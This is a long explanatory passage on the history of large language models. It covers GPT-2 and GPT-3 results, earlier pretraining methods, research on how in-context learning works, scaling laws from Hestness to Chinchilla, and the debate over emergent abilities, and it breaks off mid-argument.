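GPT-2's score of 55 on questions about a document matched or beat the scores of three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 worked examples. But it often used simple shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the document. To get summaries, the team added "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") to the end of each article. Without it the score dropped by 6.4 points, so the model was responding to a cue about the task, but the summaries often got details wrong, such as the number of cars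 in a crash. Its English-to-French translations were slightly worse than word-by-word substitution using a dictionary. Its trivia score was very low, but the questions were also hard for Alec Radford, who had thought he was good at trivia and answered 14 of 100 correctly.

The French result is probably the best evidence that ordinary text teaches tasks. The team had tried to remove non-English pages, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly 500 times less than researchers typically used to train translation systems without translated pairs. However, the prompts for translation and trivia included sample pairs that showed the model what to do, a technique that became central with GPT-3 the following year.

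Copying from the training data explains little of GPT-2's performance. On average, 3.2% of the eight-word sequences in the language-modelling test sets also occurred in WebText, less than the overlap between those test sets and their own training sets. Removing every overlapping LAMBADA passage lowered the score by only 0.3 points. Size mattered a great deal, as GPT-2, the largest of the four models, answered 5.3 times as many trivia questions correctly as the smallest. Radford and colleagues nevertheless considered GPT-2 far from usable in practice without further training. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) adds that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

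### Early pretraining and why it lost favour

GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word, an objective that was at least 16 years old. The neural language model that Bengio and colleagues published in 2003 had the same objective, though it used only a few preceding words. But it was designed to improve language modelling, and other tasks still needed other systems.

Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers used pretraining for a different reason in 2006. Networks with many layers were hard to train from random starting weights. Hinton's group trained the first layer by itself, without labels, to capture patterns in the input. They then trained each later layer on the output of the one before it, and used labels only at the end to adjust the whole network. In a related method, each layer learned to reconstruct its own input. Xiao and Zhu, who call today's approach a new paradigm, trace pretraining back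 to this period. They explain that it helped gradient descent find better solutions and reduced the risk that a network would merely memorise its labelled examples.

In 2008 Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston trained a single neural network on several language tasks, including marking parts of speech and finding names. The tasks shared word representations, which the network learned partly from unlabelled Wikipedia text by distinguishing real snippets from ones whose middle word had been replaced at random. From 2013, tools such as Google's word2vec made word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers, a standard component that anyone could download. Developers used these vectors as the first layer of a network but still trained the rest for each task.

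Meanwhile, computer vision was moving away from unsupervised pretraining. Sutskever recalls deciding about two years before AlexNet that labelled data was the way forward. He reasoned that a large, deep network could represent a good solution to a hard problem, and that a large labelled dataset would be enough to find it if someone could train such a network at all. James Martens, a fellow student in Hinton's group, then showed that a better optimisation method could train deep networks directly. Pretraining had been a way round the difficulty of training them, so it lost much of its purpose.

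Supervised learning also had a clearer justification. If a model fits its training data and has more training examples than degrees of freedom, theory guarantees that it will do well on new data of the same kind. Unsupervised methods minimised one quantity, such as the error in reconstructing an image, in the hope that the model would improve at something else. Sutskever says the old unsupervised methods did not work at small scale and that as late as 2016 researchers had no idea how to solve the problem.

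### The return of pretraining, 2015–2018

Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, carried over almost a whole network instead of just its word vectors. They pretrained an LSTM on unlabelled text and then continued training all of its weights on a labelled task. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, an LSTM trained from scratch had an error rate of 13.5%, while the best pretrained one had 7.2%. Pretraining helped partly as it had in earlier networks, by keeping the LSTM stable on long documents, but the content of the unlabelled text also mattered. On a second set of reviews, pretraining on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews cut the error from 20.3% to 16.7%. Using only word vectors learned from the same Amazon reviews gave an error of 23.3%, so the improvement must have come from the other layers.

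Dai and Le got these best results with an autoencoder, which reads a document and then reproduces it, rather than by predicting the next word. On the second set of reviews, next-word pretraining did slightly worse than no pretraining. They suspected that it taught the network to look only a few words ahead. A year later, *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) nevertheless applied next-word pretraining to both halves of networks that turn one sequence into another, such as those used for translation.

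In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained an LSTM for a month to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, of 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the review was positive or negative, although this training used no sentiment labels. A threshold on this "sentiment neuron" alone classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% using all the units. When the team fixed the unit at its positive value, the model wrote positive reviews. Sutskever describes the result as the precursor to GPT-1.

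The model was much weaker outside product reviews. It did poorly at judging how closely pairs of image captions were related, and on reviews of restaurants and other businesses it was slightly less accurate than a linear classifier that used counts of short phrases. Increasing the number of labelled business reviews from about ten to several hundred thousand improved its accuracy by little more than one percentage point. Radford and colleagues attributed this partly to the narrow training text, which contained little about hospitality or atmosphere.

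Four systems in 2018 made pretraining the normal way to build language software. ELMo, described in *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), represented each word with numbers that depended on the whole sentence, so "bank" had different numbers near "river" than near "loan". It used two LSTMs, one reading forwards and one backwards. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) reports that ELMo reduced errors by 6% to 20% relative to strong earlier systems.

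*Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) went further with ULMFiT, a method that adapts a single pretrained LSTM to each task. Howard and Ruder pretrained the LSTM on Wikipedia articles, then trained it on unlabelled text from the task, and only then used labels. With 100 labelled film reviews, ULMFiT did as well as a model trained from scratch on 1,000. When ULMFiT could also learn from 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it did as well as a model trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled ones.

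OpenAI's GPT-1 replaced the LSTM with a transformer, and BERT later used one too. Both still needed fine-tuning for each task. BERT could use the words on both sides of a missing word, so Radford and colleagues were unsure in 2019 whether GPT-2's extra data and size would make up for using only the preceding words.

### What was new and what was larger

Very little in GPT-2's method was new when it appeared in 2019. Predicting the next word with a neural network, pretraining without labels and transferring a whole network all came from earlier work, and GPT-1 had already combined them with a transformer. OpenAI described GPT-2 as "a direct scale-up" of GPT-1, with more than ten times the weights and data.

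Scale is not the whole explanation, though. The Amazon reviews used in 2017 were 38 gigabytes, almost as much text as WebText. The number of weights rose from about 80 million to 1.5 billion, but OpenAI also replaced the LSTM with a transformer and product reviews with pages on almost any subject. Because all of this changed at once, comparing the two models cannot separate the effects. The earlier model's weak results on business reviews and image captions suggest that variety mattered, as we would expect from the argument about tasks in text.

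The novelty in 2019 was mainly in how the network was used. Dai and Le had chosen unlabelled text that resembled their task, and GPT-1 and BERT needed labelled examples before they could perform a task. Radford and colleagues avoided assumptions about future tasks when they collected WebText, then tested one unchanged model on a wide range of tasks, most of which it still did badly.

Researchers still disagree about how far such learning carries over. Sutskever himself later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

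He sees the history more as continuity than as a break. He told Huang in 2023 that, after 20 years in the field, he was most surprised that it was still "the same neural network, just larger", trained with the same fundamental algorithm. In his talk on unsupervised learning, he said that most new network designs add little because the old ones can already imitate them. He made an important exception for the transformer, which he considered a big improvement because a recurrent network has to fit everything it has processed into a state of limited size.

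## Learning a task from the prompt

OpenAI included worked examples of the task in some of its GPT-2 prompts, and did so systematically with GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this in-context learning, meaning that the model performs a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Dhar's argument that LLMs are used in a new way depends heavily on this ability, since it lets people set a new task by typing. Researchers disagree about whether the model learns anything from the prompt, and about whether earlier networks could do the same.

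### Fine-tuning, recall and learning

Consider a prompt that teaches an invented rule:

lorp 3 = 7, lorp 5 = 11, lorp 10 = 21, lorp 6 =

A model that continues with 13 has inferred from three examples that "lorp" means doubling a number and adding one. Fine-tuning on many such examples would change the weights, so the model would keep the rule. In-context learning doesn't change the weights, and the model loses the rule once the prompt is gone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to "long-term memory loss".

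In-context learning can also be hard to tell apart from recall. If a prompt contains three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model can translate it only if it learned French in pretraining. The examples only indicate which of its abilities to use. The lorp prompt requires more than this, though doubling and adding one are familiar operations.

Brown and colleagues tried something similar with invented words. They gave GPT-3 at least one example of a word defined and used in a sentence, then defined a different word and asked for a sentence that used it. They defined "screeg" as to swing a sword at something, and the model wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", which puts the invented verb in the past tense but adds a stray "h".

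### What GPT-3 could do

OpenAI trained eight transformers, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens each, and called the largest GPT-3. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2 but almost the same design. Brown and colleagues tested the models with three kinds of prompt. Zero-shot prompts contained only an instruction, one-shot prompts also contained one worked example, and few-shot prompts contained as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100.

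On three sets of factual questions, GPT-3 had to answer without looking anything up:

| Correct answers | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, one-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned model without search | Fine-tuned model that searches documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 36.6% | 44.5% |
| WebQuestions | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| TriviaQA | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 60.5% | 68.0% |

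GPT-3 beat both fine-tuned systems on TriviaQA without being trained on that dataset. On WebQuestions, the examples in the prompt almost tripled its score. They can't have supplied the missing facts, because each example was about something else. Brown and colleagues suggest that the style of the questions or answers was unfamiliar and that the examples helped GPT-3 adapt to it. If so, the examples helped GPT-3 recall facts from its training more than they taught it anything new.

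Arithmetic is a better test, because a model can't have memorised every sum. These are the few-shot results:

| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| 5 | 9–10% | 9–10% |

GPT-3 also got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the three-digit test problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that the model was computing the sums, though unreliably. But its accuracy on addition fell from 80% for three-digit problems to about 25% for four-digit ones, so whatever it had learned was only partly general. The second-largest model, with 13 billion weights, solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time.

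The clearest sign of learning from the prompt came from puzzles that are unlikely to occur in ordinary text. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word from a string with a random symbol or space between each letter and the next, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It solved 8% of these zero-shot, 45% with one example and 67% with many. It almost never reversed the letters of a word correctly, even with many examples. Its tokens were often whole words, so it had no direct access to the letters.

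Other failures had less obvious causes. GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, or whether one sentence implied another. It also had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, adding one example to the prompt lowered GPT-3's score from 76.2% to 72.5%, while adding many raised it to 86.4%. The same prompts with many examples lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points. Across all the benchmarks, examples helped large models more than small ones.

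These results come from a 2020 base model, and later models do such sums easily. The results established that a network trained only to predict text could pick up at least some tasks from a prompt, but they could not show how it did so. Brown and colleagues left open how much of this was new learning and how much was recognition of tasks from pretraining.

### Induction heads

Nobody designed the transformer or next-token prediction to produce in-context learning, so researchers have had to look for its causes inside trained networks. The best-understood candidate is a small circuit that continues repeated patterns. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied this circuit in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

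Each of the attention operations that run side by side in a transformer layer is a "head". Suppose that a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" once and has now reached "Mrs" again. Two heads in different layers can work together to predict "Dursley":

1. The first head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now also holds the information that "Mrs" came before.
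2. At the second "Mrs", the later head compares its query with the keys of earlier positions. It finds a match at "Dursley", the token that followed "Mrs" last time.
3. This later head, the induction head, raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token.

The rule is that if A was followed by B earlier in the text, B is likely to follow A again. An n-gram model must have counted "Mrs Dursley" in its training text to predict "Dursley" after "Mrs", but the circuit works on any pair of tokens, even random ones. Olsson and colleagues think larger models also have looser versions, which match tokens with similar meanings. These could help a model continue a list of worked examples.

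Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers during training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and the ability to use context improved sharply in the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such change. Switching off the induction heads in small models removed much of their ability to use context. The researchers stated that their evidence for large models was only correlational.

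Their measure of in-context learning was also very broad. It was the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, which shows how much extra context helps any kind of prediction. Much of that help comes from repetition, and a model can be good at repeating names without being able to learn a task.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, separated the two by training a model with a billion weights while leaving out the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, about 32% of the total. After 5,000 training steps, the model could continue a repeated random sequence only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. Leaving out the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect.

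They then tested both models on 34 tasks in which the answer has to come from outside the prompt, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". The normal model averaged 20.6% and the altered one 19.5%. When no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question, the altered model scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. So part of the normal model's score came from copying, and learning from examples did not depend on a strong copying circuit. The scores are low and the main comparison used only one training run of each kind, but a larger pair of models showed a similar trend.

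Induction heads still matter for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that had to predict artificial token sequences with a hidden structure. When their induction heads were switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. Induction heads seem to be one mechanism among several.

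### Gradient descent inside the network

A bolder proposal is that the network trains a small model of its own while it processes the prompt. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simplified attention layer can do this for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation between inputs and outputs.

Suppose that the prompt contains two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, and asks for y when x = 3. Ordinary training would start with the model y = wx and w = 0. With a squared-error loss and a step size of 0.4, one step of gradient descent gives

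w = (0.4/2) × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2

and the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. An attention layer can reach the same answer without computing w. It uses the new input, 3, as the query, the example inputs as keys and the example outputs as values. Multiplying the query by each key gives 3 and 6, and the layer uses these as the weights on the values:

(0.4/2) × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 6

The two calculations are the same sum in a different order, even when the inputs are long lists of numbers. One step is enough in this example because of the step size. Harder problems take several steps, which a network can carry out in successive layers.

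This shows only that attention could work this way. Von Oswald and colleagues found stronger evidence when they trained single attention layers on a stream of random regression problems, and the resulting weights matched their construction. But they left out the softmax and did not train the networks on any text. They expected the result to explain "a limited part of a complex process".

### Recognising a task by Bayesian inference

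A third explanation is that the model treats the examples in a prompt as evidence about what kind of document it is continuing. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a prompt containing the statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by the unfinished sentence "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish", though "a physicist" would also be true.

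During pretraining, a model has to infer what a document is about to predict it well. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a "concept". The probability of an answer is then a sum over all the concepts the model has learned:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

If the model starts with equal odds on two concepts, lists of nationalities and lists of professions, and each example is ten times as likely under the first, the odds favor nationalities by 10 to 1 after Einstein and 100 to 1 after Gandhi. The model then gives almost all its probability to continuing Curie with a nationality. It only has to identify a concept it already has, so it needs no new skill.

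Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that the concept occurred in pretraining and certain other assumptions hold. They then trained small networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. The networks learned in context when the prompt used one of those five, but the one network tested on new concepts failed. If LLMs worked only this way, prompts could not teach them a new kind of task.

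### Enough tasks to learn a general method

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós et al., 2023) found that a transformer can solve tasks it wasn't trained on if its training included enough different tasks. Each task used a hidden list of eight numbers to turn an input, also eight numbers, into an output, with some random noise added. The transformer received up to 16 examples of a task and had to predict each output from its input and the earlier examples.

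The model has two good strategies for this. It can compare the examples with every task from training and average over those that fit. This is the Bayesian strategy of Xie and colleagues. It gives the lowest possible training loss but works badly on a new task. The model can instead use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the hidden numbers directly and works for any task of this form.

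With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved as if it used the first strategy. With more tasks, it moved towards the second. The effect of adding training data for the same tasks reversed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, more data made the model rely more on the training tasks. Above it, more data brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though averaging over the finite set of training tasks would still have given a slightly lower loss.

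So the model solved new tasks because it did not minimise its training loss perfectly. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the pretraining tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning. However, their "new" tasks were new sets of numbers for the same kind of problem, which is a much smaller step than from English grammar to an invented game. The threshold number of tasks was also higher for larger networks, perhaps because they can store more tasks separately.

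This could help explain why pretraining works so well on varied text, which contains a huge number of tasks. But nobody can count them, so we cannot say whether a given LLM is above or below such a threshold for a given kind of problem.

These explanations are partly compatible, because a Bayesian account describes which answer the model produces, while gradient descent and induction heads are ways to compute an answer. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of LLMs, still calls the mechanism an open question. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes another possible part of it, a "gate" that signals whether the prompt contains anything useful. This signal may determine whether the model uses its context at all.

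### Do the examples teach anything?

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether models learn from the examples in a prompt by replacing the correct labels with random ones. A positive film review, for instance, might be labelled "negative". They put 16 examples in each prompt and used 26 datasets, including sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and multiple-choice questions.

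A supervised classifier trained on such data would learn nothing useful. The language models, which included GPT-3, lost only 0 to 5 percentage points and usually still did better than with no examples. Other changes often lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most setups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly showed the models what the inputs, the possible answers and the format looked like. This fits the idea that the models were recognising a familiar task.

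The experiment is limited because a model that has already learned to recognize positive reviews may rely little on the 16 labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) therefore tested labels that contradicted what the models had learned, in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. They flipped every label in the prompt, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive", but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the examples keeps its usual accuracy, while one that follows them falls below 50%.

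Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, where following the flipped labels perfectly would have given 9.7%. So it had learned the reversed rule from the prompt, despite what pretraining had taught it about the words "positive" and "negative". In a second test, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which are unrelated to the task, and small models lost much of their accuracy while large ones lost little.

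Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. That is plausible for Google's PaLM models, which differed only in size and whose accuracy fell as low as 31% with flipped labels. It is less clear for OpenAI's models, because GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about 50% despite its 175 billion weights, and OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002. Later training also mattered. Versions of PaLM fine-tuned to follow instructions were better at learning "foo" and "bar" as labels, but their accuracy never fell below chance with flipped labels. A model's failure to follow odd examples is therefore poor evidence that it can't learn from them.

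The effect of wrong labels also depends on whether the model can use anything besides the examples in the prompt. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports on a transformer trained from the start to classify from examples in its context. Shuffling the labels reduced its accuracy from 78.3% to 49.6%, no better than chance.

So prompts can teach a model a rule that it would not otherwise have applied. It is less certain how far that rule can depart from what the model already knows. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), eight worked examples helped models find explanations for a set of observations when the examples were as complex as the test question. Simpler examples did not significantly improve results. The "foo" and "bar" tests also used new names for familiar categories, which are much easier to learn than an unfamiliar game.

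### Was it new?

Neural networks could learn within a sequence long before GPT-3. In *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent* (2001), Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell trained an LSTM on sequences of inputs and outputs from many mathematical functions. The network could then estimate a new function from the examples in a single sequence, with its weights fixed. In this approach, called meta-learning or learning to learn, slow training of the weights produces a network that can adapt quickly without changing them. Brown and colleagues cite the 2001 paper as related work and describe in-context learning as a form of meta-learning.

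The mechanism also has a precedent in earlier neural network research. In 1992, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed "fast weights", temporary connections that one network sets for another as it processes a sequence. They are mathematically equivalent to the simplified attention in von Oswald and colleagues' construction.

The earlier networks learned to learn because researchers built the training data for that purpose, with a new task in every sequence. GPT-3, however, acquired the ability from ordinary text. Chan, Santoro and colleagues investigated what makes this possible in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). They trained networks on sequences of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to label. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorise the labels. The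 test used two characters that the network had never seen, with labels assigned at random, so the network could work out the right label only from the examples in the sequence.

Transformers passed this test if the training data resembled language in two ways. It had to be "bursty", meaning that an item that appears once is likely to reappear soon, as a character's name does in a novel. It also had to contain many rare items, which are harder to memorise. At first, networks that learned well from context were bad at remembering labels from training. Networks could do both when a few items were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions found in natural languages.

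Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, did not learn in context when trained on the same data, even with as many weights as the transformers. Chan and colleagues concluded that both the architecture and the data were essential. If that were generally true, in-context learning from ordinary data would be a strong reason to call the transformer a new method.

Other comparisons gave different results. On the artificial text of Xie and colleagues, an LSTM reached 95.8% accuracy, while a transformer with four times as many weights reached 84.7%. The process that generated the text resembles the way an LSTM works, which may have given the LSTM an advantage. Ivan Lee and co-workers later compared thirteen architectures in *Is Attention Required for ICL?* and found that all of them, including recurrent ones, could learn in context under some conditions. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning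 in transformers* (2026) cites a paper on in-context learning in chemical reaction networks, which have no attention. *Nested Learning* (2025) points out that Brown and colleagues' original definition of in-context learning fits a language model of any architecture, and that later theory narrowed it to transformers.

The case for a new method is therefore weak, but the case for a new kind of use is much stronger. The LSTM of 2001 could learn only the kind of function it had been trained on, while GPT-3 could attempt translation, arithmetic and tasks involving invented words in the same format. But the contrast between deliberate and accidental learning has faded since 2020, because developers again often train models to learn from context on purpose, by including worked examples in the prompts they use for fine-tuning.

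## Scaling laws and emergent abilities

GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time, while the next-largest model in the same series did so less than 10% of the time. On tests like this, language models appear to gain abilities suddenly as they grow. Their loss, however, falls so regularly with size that developers can predict it before starting a large training run. The claim that LLMs brought a jump in capability therefore looks much stronger when judged by test scores than by loss.

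### Power laws before GPT

Researchers first saw this regularity in older kinds of neural network. Half a year before OpenAI released GPT-1, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang et al., 2017) measured how a network's error falls as its training set grows. The study, done at Baidu with about 50 years of GPU time, covered machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, the researchers trained models on subsets of a large dataset, starting at about 0.1% of the whole and roughly doubling the size each time. They searched for the best model size for each subset and tested all the models on the same held-out examples.

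In all four fields the error followed a power law:

error = a × m^(−b)

Here m is the amount of training data, a is a constant that depends on the problem, and b determines how fast the error falls. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope −b. The translation networks, LSTMs with an attention layer, had a b of 0.128, so doubling the data multiplied their error by 2^(−0.128), or 0.915. The recurrent language models, including LSTMs, had one of the flattest lines, with a b of about 0.07, so each doubling lowered the loss by about 5%. Most statistical theory predicted a b of 0.5 or 1, and a b of 0.5 would have meant a drop of 29% per doubling. Hestness and colleagues could not explain why the measured exponents were so small.

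On a log-log plot of error against training data, the line is straight only in the middle. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing, and with enough data, its error reaches a floor set by the unpredictability of the task. Better network designs moved the line down but did not make it steeper.

Hestness and colleagues cite an even earlier example, a 2001 experiment in which Michele Banko and Eric Brill used up to a billion words of text to train programs to choose between commonly confused words. The error in that experiment also seems to follow a power law. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) lists further examples from 2015, 2017 and 2018. Like the steady gains of Google's n-gram translation models, these results support the case for continuity.

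### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and co-workers at OpenAI extended this work to transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They varied the number of weights, the amount of text and the amount of computation. The loss followed a power law in each of these as long as the other two were not holding the model back, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. For the number of weights N, they found

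L = (N₀ / N)^0.076

where L is the loss and N₀ is a constant. A model with ten times as many weights had a loss about 16% lower. Making the network deeper and narrower, or shallower and wider, hardly mattered if the total stayed the same.

The formula can't hold forever, because it lets the loss fall to zero and no model can predict text perfectly. The more famous formula, which DeepMind published two years later, includes a floor:

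L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model. The second term is the extra loss from having only N weights, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and co-workers, reports E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, based on more than 400 trained models.

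For a model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens, N^α is about 1,148 and D^β is about 766. The second term is then 406.4/1,148, or 0.354, and the third is 410.7/766, or 0.536. Adding E gives a loss of 2.58. The same calculation works for two of DeepMind's large models, Gopher and Chinchilla:

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
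| Small example | 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.354 | 0.536 | 2.58 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so Chinchilla took about 4,900 times as much as the small example. The extra computation lowers the perplexity from 13.2 to 7.0, and each further reduction takes more computation than the last. Gopher took almost as much computation as Chinchilla, but most of its remaining loss comes from training on too little text. Chinchilla also did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

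Kaplan and co-workers recommended spending extra computation mostly on model size. With ten times the computation, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and co-workers recommended increasing both in equal proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) summarises later research into why the recommendations differed. Kaplan's team at OpenAI had used small models, left some of the weights out of the count and kept one training setting the same for all model sizes. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight, and Chinchilla on 20. Olmo 3 was trained on more than 170, because developers often accept a less efficient training run to get a smaller model that is cheaper to use.

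The published Chinchilla formula also contained an error. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and co-workers at the research group Epoch AI recovered the data from a graph in DeepMind's paper and found that the formula fitted it poorly. Their fit was E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. It gives a loss of 2.53 for the small example and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so the predictions barely change, but the recommended balance between weights and tokens changes a lot. With Chinchilla's computation, the published constants give an optimum of about 32 billion weights and 3 trillion tokens, while the corrected ones give about 73 billion weights and 1.3 trillion tokens. The model that DeepMind trained was close to the corrected optimum because DeepMind had also estimated the balance in two other ways.

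Fits like these can predict the loss of models much larger than the ones they are based on. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. Users found GPT-4 a startling advance even though its loss was close to what OpenAI had predicted.

### What the transformer added

If the scaling curves of all network designs have the same slope, as Hestness and colleagues thought, then an LSTM could match a transformer by using a fixed multiple of the computation, say ten times as much. They had not tested a transformer, though, because Google had published the design only six months before their paper.

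Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs using small language models of 1.6 to 29 million weights. They expressed the difference as a compute-equivalent gain, where a gain of 10 means that the better design reaches the same loss with a tenth of the computation. Before comparing losses, they subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9. The transformer's gain was 7.9 at an adjusted loss of 3.4, and 29 at an adjusted loss of 2.5, which takes more computation to reach. Extrapolating the two trends to the amounts of computation researchers used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77.

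The transformer's line is steeper, so its advantage grows with scale. Later refinements had little effect on the slope. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" transformer without four improvements that developers adopted after 2017, such as newer ways to represent a token's position, and its line was almost parallel to the current design's. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, made no clear difference to the slope either.

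The difference in slope is likely due to how well each architecture uses long contexts. Kaplan and co-workers had found that their LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers did, but stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens of context, while the transformers kept improving to the end of the passage.

These results suggest that progress in language models depended less on many separate inventions than the usual account implies. Anson Ho and co-workers estimated in 2024 that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, though a later critique by Parker Whitfill puts the figure about ten times lower. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 3,360-fold gain over an LSTM at 2023 scale. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes, the switch to the transformer and the move from Kaplan's balance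 of model size and data to Chinchilla's. At small scale, all the improvements they examined together gave less than a 100-fold gain.

The large figures are extrapolated over many orders of magnitude from very small models, and nobody has trained an LSTM at 2023 scale to check them. The LSTM also had only one layer, although two layers did worse in the researchers' tests. A difference in slope is still plausible, since Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found one between LSTMs and transformers for speech in 2021.

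If the slopes do differ, "a new method" and "more scale" are compatible explanations of what LLMs can do. The transformer was a useful improvement in a small experiment in 2017 and became a decisive one as budgets grew. This is the best evidence that LLMs depend on a method that earlier deep learning lacked, but it concerns only the transformer, not whether training on unlabelled text was new.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

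Loss can fall smoothly without every skill improving smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei, Yi Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted such an ability.

Arithmetic was one of their main examples. On a set of problems that included three-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Scores on other tasks, such as answering exam questions in many subjects, also stayed at chance level and then rose steeply. The size at which the rise began differed between families of models, so it did not depend on the task alone.

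The GPT-4 Technical Report describes a task on which a scaling trend reversed. In this task, called "hindsight neglect", a model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they grew larger. Extrapolating that trend would have predicted a very low score for GPT-4, but it got almost everything right.

If new abilities really appear without warning, LLMs might differ in kind from earlier systems, and safety testing would be harder because tests on a small model would not show what a large one can do. In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the sudden jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the answers.

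Suppose that a correct answer has ten tokens, that a model gets each one right with probability p, and that errors are independent. The probability that the whole answer is right is then p¹⁰:

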